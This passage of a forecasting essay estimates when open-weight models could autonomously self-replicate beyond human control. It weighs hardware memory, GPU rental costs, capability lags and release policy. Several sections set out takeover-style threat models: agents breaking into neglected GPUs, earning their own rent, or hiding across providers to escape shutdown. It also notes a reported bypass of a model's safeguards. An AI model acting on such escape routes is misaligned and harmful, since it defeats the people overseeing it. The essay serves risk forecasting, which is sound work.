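The files for Qwen3.5-122B in Palisade's experiment were about 119 GB, or roughly one byte per parameter, so this was probably an 8-bit version. Air and colleagues ran it on two H100 GPUs with 80 GB each, because it would not fit on one. Qwen3.6-27B needed only one A100, an older data-centre GPU, also with 80 GB.

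Kimi K3 is more than a hundred times the size of Qwen3.6-27B, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit weights, so the published files already include the easiest memory saving. The programmer Willison (2026) found that they still take up 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists only 104 billion parameters as active for any one token, since each token uses just 16 of the model's 896 "experts". This greatly reduces the computation needed but not the memory, because the next token may need different experts.

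The setup guide *Kimi K3* for vLLM, a popular program for running open-weight models, lists a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 GPUs or eight comparable AMD chips. Moonshot recommends 64 or more for efficiency, but a replicator with no customers could manage with eight.

People do run very large models on less hardware. Willison (2025) described a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking, with a trillion parameters, ran on two high-end Mac desktops and wrote about 3,500 tokens in about four minutes, or 15 tokens a second. Running Kimi K3 on weaker machines means giving up more accuracy or speed. According to the technology site KOCPC, a version compressed to roughly one bit per parameter still takes 594 GB and keeps only about 79% of the original's accuracy. A laptop can also read the weights from its disk as it runs, but Faizee, in *Kimi K3 GGUF*, reports about 16 seconds per token for one such attempt.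 At that speed, 3,500 tokens would take more than fifteen hours.

### When frontier performance reaches a gaming card

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025) measured how long it takes for a model that fits on one gaming card to match the best model of any kind. To find the largest model each card could hold, the researchers added up the memory needed for the 4-bit weights, about 2 GB for running the software, and 6.6 GB for the model's record of the text it is working on, assumed to be 8,000 tokens long. A 27-billion-parameter model then just fits on an RTX 4090, and a 40-billion-parameter model on the newer RTX 5090.

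They then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best small open-weight models and another to the best scores overall, and averaged the gap between the lines in months. The lag was 7.4 months on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge and reasoning) and 6.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, although the small models were gaining about 125 points a year there, compared with 80 for the frontier.

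Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. The three shorter figures are not independent, because the Artificial Analysis index overlaps with GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The four measures also provide little evidence about how models perform as agents, since none involves a task like running a server for a week.

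The memory allowance is also tight for an agent. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, which would raise the text record from 6.6 GB to about 15 GB. With the weights and software, a 27-billion-parameter model would then need about 31 GB and would no longer fit even on the RTX 5090. The record can be shrunk, but an agent that has to remember a long series of commands will reach this limit sooner than a chatbot.

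As of late November 2026, Epoch AI had listed no newer estimate for consumer hardware, so the finding is more than a year old. In Palisade's 2026 test, the best open-weight model was Qwen3.6-27B, which is under Epoch AI's 40-billion-parameter limit, so the need for a small model added no delay on that easy version of replication. But the model ran on an 80 GB data-centre GPU, and a version compressed to fit a gaming card might do worse.

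The other evidence is a forecast from a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on a single RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months. Closed models reached about GLM-5.2's level between December 2025 and February 2026, so the lag would be about two years. This is one speaker's guess, but GLM-5.2 is much better at long tasks than the models in Epoch AI's study, and that skill may be harder to fit into a small model than skill at exam questions.

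### Why the two lags overlap

Epoch AI measured the consumer lag from the frontier, not from the best open-weight model. Models that run on gaming cards are six to twelve months behind the frontier, and that figure already includes the four-month lag of open-weight models in general. Adding the two lags to get ten to sixteen months would count those four months twice.

Suppose a closed model first reaches some capability level in January, a huge open-weight model reaches it in May, and an open-weight model that fits on a gaming graphics card reaches it in October. The capability lag is four months. The consumer lag is nine months, which includes those four, so waiting for a model that runs on consumer hardware adds only five. Adding the two lags to get thirteen months would count the first four twice.

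The consumer lag cannot be shorter than the general lag at the same level, because small open-weight models count toward both. The two are equal when the first open-weight model to reach the level is a small one. Epoch AI put the average general lag in 2025 at three months, which suggests an extra wait of three to nine months for a model that runs on a gaming card. That range is rough, because it comes from subtracting the results of two studies that used different tests and different rules for catching up.

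### What it costs to keep a copy running

An agent that rents its hardware has to pay for as long as it runs. Air and colleagues give prices of $1 to $2 an hour for the A100 and $5 to $8 for the two H100s. At those prices, running nonstop for 30 days would cost $720 to $1,440 on the A100 and $3,600 to $5,760 on the two H100s.

| Hardware | Model | Rent per hour | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|
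| One RTX 5090 | Up to about 40 billion parameters, 4-bit | From $0.14 | From $100 |
| One A100 | Qwen3.6-27B | $1–2 | $720–1,440 |
| Two H100s | Qwen3.5-122B | $5–8 | $3,600–5,760 |
| Eight B300s | Kimi K3 | About $87 | About $62,500 |

Palisade's prices from May still held in the autumn. On 3 November, the rental marketplace Akash (2026) listed averages of $1.49 an hour for an A100 and $2.73 for an H100. The figure for Kimi K3 uses the late-November rate of $10.85 an hour per B300 from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists a B300 for as little as $3.51 an hour, and eight at that price would cost about $20,000 a month. The RTX 5090 rate also comes from GPUTable. Providers can often interrupt the cheapest rentals, which would make it harder for a system to keep itself running.

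An agent on an A100 would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to cover its hardware rent, and one running Kimi K3 would have to earn about $2,100. Each new copy on its own hardware would have to do the same. There is very little evidence of what agents can earn unaided. In July 2026, an agent on a platform called iLands told the philosopher Toby Ord by email that it had published three pieces in twelve days and earned nothing. This is only one case, and scams or skilled freelance work might pay better. An agent that can do some online jobs could plausibly earn $24 a day, but $2,100 a day is more than most human experts make.

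For a single agent, buying Kimi K3's output from a host is much cheaper than renting the hardware. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million tokens of output, $3 per million of new input and $0.30 per million of input its servers recently processed. An agent that reads 20 million tokens a day, nine-tenths of them recently processed, and writes one million would pay about $26 a day, or just under $800 a month. A private server would be cheaper only if it did the work of about 80 such agents. An agent short of money therefore has a strong reason to stay with a host, which can cut it off.

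### Are there machines for the taking?

An agent that breaks into other people's machines doesn't pay to rent hardware, so its supply depends on how many suitable machines it could find. People who discussed this in the second half of 2026 disagreed sharply about the number.

In one forecast, open-weight models became capable enough with Kimi K3, and cost is the only remaining obstacle. The author estimates that running a frontier model takes about a million dollars' worth of GPUs, too much for a group of agents that is "open to a bit of cyber-crime", and expects this obstacle to disappear once models can run on cheaper hardware. The argument about cost is stronger than the one about capability. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, it completed their simulated network in only one of ten runs, even though nobody was defending the network.

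Others think smaller models and neglected machines will be enough. They point out that universities have capable GPUs, including at least one A100, that nobody is using or monitoring. They expect a worm to take computing power wherever it finds it. The worm that Guan and colleagues built supports this view, since its model ran on a single A100. One commenter added that a somewhat larger model, about the size of DeepSeek's V4 Flash, could run more slowly without a GPU on servers with 256 GB of ordinary memory.

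A sceptic answered that those GPUs are idle because they can't run a useful coding agent. If small models improved enough to change that, the owners would start using the machines, and human criminals would want them too. Criminals running strong agents on large servers would take over the machines first, leaving few for an autonomous system.

Palisade's results count against the first half of this reply. A model on one A100 broke into a weakly protected machine and copied itself there in a third of attempts. That model is useful enough for a replicator, even if no programmer would choose it for work. The second half is more persuasive, because a machine becomes more valuable to everyone as the models it can run improve. Rental prices already reflect some of this. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 prices and a rush for rental capacity, and listed the popularity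 of open models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5 as one cause.

The shortage is uneven, though. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracked prices at 75 providers from October 2024 to November 2026. The median price for the newest GPUs rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour. For the generation that includes the A100 and H100, it rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and for older ones it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Machines that can hold Kimi K3 are scarce, expensive and likely to have an owner who checks on them. There is less competition for single A100s, so some are probably neglected, but nobody has published a count of those an agent could reach and break into.

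Competition from criminals would also reduce the supply without ending it, and a criminal who controls such machines might release a replicator on them. The sceptic expects governments and large marketplaces to shut down hosts that tolerate this. A sample of 1,024 rental listings on one marketplace gives that view some support, since more than half were in the United States and Canada. The rest were spread over 23 other countries and territories, so a complete crackdown would need wide cooperation.

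### Which lag fits which forecast

A forecast about one system on rented servers should use the lag for open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI estimates that this lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026, although private tests suggest it is longer. If the system has to carry out a long attack, six to eight months is a better estimate. Hardware adds no further delay if someone can pay for it, since anyone with $62,500 a month can rent enough to run Kimi K3 as soon as its weights are public. Without a backer, the agent has to earn the rent itself, so the date depends more on its income than on its benchmark scores.

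A forecast about many copies on ordinary machines should use the consumer lag, measured from the closed frontier, with no further delay added. Epoch AI's range of six to twelve months is best read as a minimum, because it comes from short tests and small amounts of text. If Osman is right about GLM-5.2, the lag for agents that can sustain long tasks is closer to two years. A single A100 falls between the two cases because it has more than twice the memory of a gaming card, but a worm will find far fewer A100s than gaming cards.

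The forecast event is more likely to involve ordinary machines, because a provider can switch off a rented server. To get beyond anyone's control, a system would have to spread across many providers, hide from them, or move onto machines whose owners don't know it is there.

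## What could widen or close the gap?

Open-weight developers have far less computing power than the leading closed developers, but they make up part of the difference by copying them. These two effects have roughly offset each other, so the capability lag on Epoch AI's general index has stayed at a few months. The lag could change slowly if one side gains many more chips, or suddenly if the few companies that publish strong models stop.

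### Ten times less computing power

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so a company with fewer chips can test fewer ideas.

A simple model turns this shortage into a lag. Suppose closed developers have *R* times as much effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips, and that theirs grows by a factor of *g* each year. Then:

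lag in years = log *R* / log *g*

If *R* and *g* are both 10, open-weight models are a year behind. If copying lets their developers manage with a quarter of the computing power, *R* falls to 2.5 and the lag to just under five months. The values for copying and growth are invented to illustrate how the lag responds to changes in *R* and *g*. When *g* is 10, doubling *R* adds 3.6 months to any lag. Faster progress shortens the lag if *R* stays the same. With *R* at 2.5, raising *g* from 10 to 20 cuts the lag to less than four months.

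The gap in training compute between open-weight and closed models has grown, but Epoch AI guesses that the overall shortage hasn't changed much, which would explain the steady lag. Epoch thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls restrict the chips Chinese companies can buy. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap may be widening.

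Chinese companies can get around the controls by smuggling chips, using foreign hardware remotely or making chips in China, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The controls may also change. On 2 December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) described a choice between bargaining with China over them and enforcing them firmly, and called a middle path more likely than either.

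Closed developers can also run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research. In April, Epoch AI thought the benefit was noticeable at most, but expected it to become much larger within a few years. A larger benefit would increase *R* even if everyone's share of the chips stayed the same.

### How quickly methods spread

Open-weight developers don't have to invent everything they use. Researchers talk and change jobs, and a successful product shows rivals which approach is worth trying. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

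In biology, a small academic team similarly imitated AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. Their version scored about 80% on an accuracy measure, compared with 90% for the original.

Epoch AI doubts that open-weight developers can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power by copying closed developers' methods. Closed developers also learn from open-weight ones. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a new training run, while its rivals kept improving.

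Developers can improve some skills without training a new base model. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card (2026) attributes all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains an existing base model to carry out tasks. The two releases were about two months apart. In Z.ai's tests, scores rose from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench and from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks.

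An open-weight model that can't quite replicate may need only a few months of further training rather than a larger successor, because replication involves installing software and keeping servers running, which is mostly command-line work.

Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed developer jumps ahead, the others work out what it did, and the gap closes again. OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the current era of AI agents, down from 120 days in the previous era. Rivals therefore see new methods sooner but have less time to catch up before the next release.

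### What distillation contributes

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to another model and trains its own model on the responses. As CNAS points out, the developer can target particular skills by choosing the prompts, and many companies legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models.

The dispute is about companies that train on a rival's model outputs without permission. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. In a joint report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

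Distilling a model doesn't take much data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens. At the $15 per million tokens that Moonshot charges for Kimi K3's output, that much text would cost $60,000. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each was 10,000 tokens long, MiniMax would have collected at least 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used.

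How much computing power distillation saves is much less certain. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, it cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, but at least a hundredfold on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Epoch AI distrusts such a large difference and looks for evidence from broader sets of tests. One example is Olmo 3, which beat the best other open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training method, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving there.

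Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can give a several-fold saving across a broad range of abilities and a larger one for narrow skills. Distillation is therefore the most important force shortening the lag, but it probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage by itself.

Smaller models also benefit less from distillation. On GPQA-Diamond, R1 scored 71.5%, while its distilled versions scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters, 49.1% with 7 billion and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. On MATH, however, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 92.8%, close to R1's 97.3%. A small distilled model can therefore look almost as good as its teacher on one test and much worse on another. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also warned in a memo reported by ASIS International that distilled models could appear comparable on select benchmarks. This would help explain why open-weight models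 lag further behind on private tests than on public ones.

Distillation probably helps less with long tasks. Epoch AI cites Nathan Lambert's argument that a model typically needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error, to reason well in many environments. A developer has to build those environments and pay for the training. Z.ai did this for GLM-5.3, training it on hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

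The chairmen's finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models is plausible but easy to overstate. If American companies blocked all unauthorised distillation, the lag would probably grow, but Chinese developers would still have their own training methods and every open-weight model already released.

### Decisions about release

A model counts as open-weight only once its developer publishes the weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security companies could use the model in the meantime.

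Waiting two weeks to publish a model's weights adds little to a lag of four to seven months. Moonshot had planned to publish Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing it, so a gap of this length isn't unusual even without a safety review. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further with their best hacking models. Both require organisations to register before using them, with no set end date, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

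A leading developer's decision to stop publishing its model weights would matter far more. Companies have changed their minds about this several times. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in July 2024 called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but by April 2026 Meta reportedly intended to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Alibaba publishes most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Baidu went the other way and released ERNIE 4.5 openly, citing DeepSeek's example.

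These decisions have left the open frontier dependent on China. In February, Lambert (2026) noted in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the open models people were discussing had all come from China over the previous year, but had almost always been Meta's before that. Raschka's figures for 3 December suggest that the lag could have been almost three months longer without any recent Chinese releases.

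Chinese companies have reasons to keep publishing their models' weights. According to *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, most Chinese labs publish their weights, and wide adoption helps them improve their models. But the House Homeland Security Committee says that leading developers are making heavy losses and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Such licences may bring in money from those users, but they won't deter someone who wants to release a self-replicating AI.

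Closed developers' decisions also affect the lag, partly because they determine which models others can copy. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable and Mythos models (Potkin, 2026, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, Reuters). Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government later lifted the controls on Fable, but in July only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos. Distilling a model requires querying it, so restrictions like these should lengthen the lag if they last.

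They can also make the lag look shorter. While Fable was unavailable, comparing publicly available models would have shown a smaller gap, even though no open-weight model had improved. The House chairmen avoid this problem by comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They conclude that assuming a six-month American lead in cybersecurity is no longer safe. But five months is not much less than six, and the figure comes from one test by one American company.

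### Rules on use and rules on publication

Most of the American proposals concern who may use Chinese models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the twelve recommendations the chairmen made in November 2026, including a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The bar might protect government systems, but it wouldn't change when anyone else could download the weights, and someone who launches a replicating agent probably wouldn't be seeking federal contracts.

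Some of the proposals could affect the lag indirectly. The chairmen want to penalise illicit distillation, which would tend to lengthen the lag, and to build up American open-weight models, which could shorten it. A bill advancing in Congress in September would also promote American open models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If the bill led to a model better than the Chinese ones, the open-weight crossing date would come sooner.

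Voluntary testing delays a model's release only if the developer waits for the results. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 shortly before its planned release, and the weights are now public. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. An American rule could stop American companies from publishing or hosting weights, but a Chinese developer could still publish its weights on a server outside the United States.

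China is better placed to delay publication because its companies release the strongest models. In July, Potkin reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. Legal experts at a roundtable in May had suggested three tiers of regulation: a simple filing for basic open-source tools, a security review for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or overseas use for the most sensitive.

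On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and invited comments until 15 November. According to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, the list includes thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter threshold. The capability threshold could apply to any open-weight model close enough to the frontier to shorten the lag.

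The proposal treats weights more strictly than services. Foreigners could keep using a restricted model through its developer's website or app, but a company would have to register before transferring the model itself (ChinaTechNews, *China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). This distinction matters for replication because the developer can still cut off users of its service.

Registration seems to have been quick so far. The state-affiliated account announced on 22 October, six days after the proposal, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the government was still taking comments. If registration takes days, it adds less to the lag than Z.ai's voluntary delay did. But a refusal could keep a model closed indefinitely, and the open-weight crossing date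 would then depend on the next-best developer.

Even a complete ban would come too late for GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and the other models people have already downloaded.

### The line that reached zero

The simplest way to forecast the lag is to extend its past trend, but this can mislead. In June 2026, Dborin drew a trend line that put the lag at zero on 3 December, and warned against trusting it.

Much of the apparent progress came from programming. The lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two on the coding index, but it had grown moderately on most of the other measures Dborin examined. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the same month, also reported that the lag had widened slightly.

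On 3 December, open-weight models were still 93 days behind by Raschka's count. Raschka used a different index from Dborin's, so this isn't an exact test of the line. But yaroslavvb had put the lag at 3.4 months in June on Dborin's index, which suggests that the lag changed little over the six months in which the line fell to zero.

Given its causes, the lag shouldn't be expected to follow a line like this to zero. Copying methods and distilling outputs work well when a closed model is far ahead, because there is a lot to copy. They help less as the gap closes, and neither can take an open-weight model past the models it learns from. To catch up and stay level, open-weight developers would need comparable computing power or better ideas of their own, and a falling lag in coding is not evidence that they have either.

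Extending a rising trend would be just as risky. The lag grew on both public and private benchmarks after R1's release in January 2025, but closed developers made new advances in that time, and rivals usually reproduce such advances within months. The lag would keep growing only if closed developers made advances faster than others could copy them, or kept their best models where others couldn't learn from them.

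## How does a lag estimate change the forecast date?

In the open-weight route, someone downloads a capable model and runs it, and the system ends up outside anyone's control. A forecaster can date its first appearance by adding three terms:

first appearance = closed crossing date + capability lag + deployment delay

The closed crossing date is the day a public closed model first becomes able to replicate. The capability lag runs from that day until a developer publishes the weights of a model that can do the same. The deployment delay covers the remaining steps, in which someone has to launch the model and then stop directing it or lose control of it, and the system has to last as long as the forecaster's definition requires.

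Each extra month of lag moves the forecast date by one month. How much that matters depends on how large the other two terms are and how well they are known.

### Evidence for the three terms

No test measures the whole of replication, so a forecaster usually has to extend a trend to estimate when closed models will cross the threshold. METR extended a trend when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It estimated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing and moved the starting point back about two months, in case OpenAI had already been using a similar model privately. It then took a deliberately high projection, the 97.5th percentile, for each future date, which gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

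METR judged that even a horizon just under 20 hours would be too short for an agent to acquire and defend the resources it needed, especially while evading law enforcement and fraud investigators. Public models have since reached 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, so this is no longer a reason to rule out replication. But nobody has established how long a horizon would be enough. METR also found that agents did worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Some that could solve many one-hour programming tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

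The projected date for reaching a threshold can be very uncertain, even on an existing benchmark. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted when agents would score 90% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. It used release dates to project models' ratings on a public leaderboard, then used those ratings to project Cybench scores. The central estimate was December 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from April 2026 to April 2029. With a basic scaffold, the central estimate was six months later, in June 2027. Changing the assumed lag from four months to ten would move a forecast by about as much.

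The evidence for the lag is better, because researchers have measured it many times. Four values cover most of the range:

- 4 months, the average that Epoch AI found for general ability in early 2026
- 7 months, the top of the ranges for hacking from Barry and AISI
- 10 months, the top of the range on private tests
- 12 months, the top of the range for models that fit on a gaming card, which already includes the hardware delay

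A newer result puts the lag at about five months, between the two lowest values. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same.

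Nobody has measured the deployment delay, so any value for it is an assumption. The wait for a first attempt is probably short. ChaosGPT, an agent told to destroy humanity, appeared the month after GPT-4's release. Safeguards on open-weight models are also unlikely to delay people for long. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

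The wait for an attempt that lasts could be much longer. Suppose people make two serious attempts a month, at random times, and each has a 5% chance of lasting. The average wait is then 1 ÷ (2 × 0.05), or ten months, with a 50% chance of success within about seven months. At ten attempts a month, the average wait falls to two months. These rates are invented, but they show that the deployment delay could easily be longer than the lag.

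### Two worked forecasts

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that closed models cross the threshold on 1 February 2027 and that the deployment delay is three months.

| Assumed lag | Where the lag comes from | Open-weight crossing | First appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | General ability | 1 June 2027 | 1 September 2027 |
| 7 months | Hacking | 1 September 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
| 10 months | Private tests | 1 December 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
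| 12 months | Gaming cards | 1 February 2028 | 1 May 2028 |

The open-weight crossing is between 6 and 14 months away, counting from 1 December 2026. Every row depends on the closed crossing date as well as the choice of lag. Moving the closed crossing date by half a year would move all the results by half a year.

Now suppose instead that closed models already crossed on 1 June 2026, with the same three-month deployment delay. This is also only an assumption.

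| Assumed lag | Open-weight crossing | Wait from 1 December 2026 | First appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 October 2026 | None | 1 January 2027 |
| 7 months | 1 January 2027 | 1 month | 1 April 2027 |
| 10 months | 1 April 2027 | 4 months | 1 July 2027 |
| 12 months | 1 June 2027 | 6 months | 1 September 2027 |

The shortest and longest lags still differ by eight months, but the lag now determines whether open-weight models have already crossed or are half a year away. If someone observed the closed crossing, its date is settled, so the open-weight crossing date depends only on the lag, and the first appearance depends on the lag and the deployment delay.

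### What a lag is worth in capability

If the trend is steady, a lag makes the closed frontier's time horizon 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) times as long as that of the best open-weight model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. Slower growth makes this multiple smaller. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking tasks since 2024, and METR (2026) gives about seven months for its original software tasks between 2019 and 2025.

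| Lag | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 5.7 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 1.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 7 months | 3.8 times | 2.3 times | 2.0 times |
| 10 months | 6.9 times | 3.4 times | 2.7 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 4.3 times | 3.3 times |

At the current rate, the length of tasks that AI models can complete grows by a factor of about 3.2 in six months. A six-month disagreement over the lag therefore changes the forecast date as much as a 3.2-fold disagreement over the task length required for replication.

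Suppose one forecaster thinks that replication requires a 40-hour time horizon. Closed models were at 27 hours in late November 2026. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, they would reach 40 hours in 3.6 × log₂(40/27) months, or about two, which is late January 2027. With a ten-month lag, open-weight models would get there in late November 2027. Another forecaster thinks that replication requires 127 hours, which closed models would reach in late July 2027, but assumes a four-month lag and so arrives at the same date for open-weight models. Both requirements are invented, and published evidence doesn't settle which is closer to the truth.

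The required level of reliability can move the date just as far. METR expected the tasks a model completes 80% of the time to be about a quarter as long as those it completes 50% of the time. A factor of four is two doublings, or about seven months at the current rate. A forecaster who thinks a replicator needs 80% reliability on some long task should therefore put the crossing date about seven months later than one who thinks 50% is enough.

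The forecast date also depends on how much computation a model can use. In Lyptus Research's tests, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon for hacking rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million. At that study's doubling time, the increase equals ten months of progress. If open-weight models benefit as much, someone willing to spend more could get one to replicate months before small-budget tests suggest it can. DeepSeek V4-Pro's advertised prices would make the extra tokens affordable.

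Converting a lag from months to a factor in time horizon is more reliable than estimating the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a 3.6-month doubling time, that error would move the date when closed models cross the threshold by more than four months. A 10% error in the doubling time would only change the factor for a 12-month lag from 10 to between 8 and 13.

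METR (2026) warned in January that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because some of the error affects all of them in the same way. This precision helps more with estimating the lag, which depends on comparing models, than with estimating when closed models cross the threshold, which depends on how long a task a model can complete.

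Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Replication almost certainly involves tasks longer than 30 minutes, where the conversion works better.

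### How the uncertainties combine

If the closed crossing date and the lag are independent, their variances add. Suppose the closed crossing date has a standard deviation of 6 months and the lag has one of 3 months. The open-weight crossing date then has a standard deviation of √(6² + 3²), or about 6.7 months. Uncertainty in the lag therefore widens the spread by only about 12%, while a seven-month lag moves the middle of the forecast seven months later.

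The choice of lag therefore strongly affects the probability of an early date. The next table assumes a closed crossing on 1 February 2027, a fixed deployment delay of three months and a normal distribution.

| Average lag | Median first appearance | Chance by 1 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 September 2027 | 67% |
| 7 months | 1 December 2027 | 50% |
| 10 months | 1 March 2028 | 33% |
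| 12 months | 1 May 2028 | 23% |

A standard deviation of six months for the closed crossing may be too small. Apollo Research's interval for Cybench spanned three years, from eight months before its central estimate to 28 months after. A symmetrical interval of that width would correspond to a standard deviation of about nine months. The assumed distribution also implies a 37% chance that closed models had already crossed by 1 December 2026. A forecaster with good evidence that they hadn't should remove that part of the distribution, which would make every median later.

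Treating the deployment delay as fixed hides even more uncertainty. In the example with two attempts a month, the delay's mean and standard deviation are both ten months. Including this variation would raise the total standard deviation from 6.7 months to about 12. The delay is also skewed toward long values, with a median of only seven months. Medians of skewed quantities can't simply be added, and doing so here will usually give a date that is too early.

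The terms may not be independent either. If the closed crossing date and the lag have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their sum is:

√(6² + 3² + 2 × ρ × 6 × 3)

The uncertainty in the open-weight crossing date is 7.9 months if the correlation between the closed crossing date and the lag is +0.5, and 5.2 months if it is −0.5. With the negative correlation, the open-weight date is less uncertain than the closed one because an early closed crossing tends to come with a long lag.

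The date when closed models reach the replication threshold could be positively or negatively correlated with the length of the lag. Faster progress for everyone would bring an earlier date and a shorter lag, which is a positive correlation. If AI speeds up research mainly at the closed developers, the earlier date would come with a longer lag, and the correlation would be negative.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026), so outsiders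 can't check this properly. So far, the lag has stayed at a few months despite the acceleration, so zero is a reasonable starting value for the correlation. Values of +0.5 and −0.5 are worth trying as a check.

### Levels that open-weight models haven't reached

A capability level that open-weight models haven't matched can still enter an estimate as a minimum lag, just as a patient still alive when a medical study ends provides a minimum survival time. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, can combine these minimums with the completed lags.

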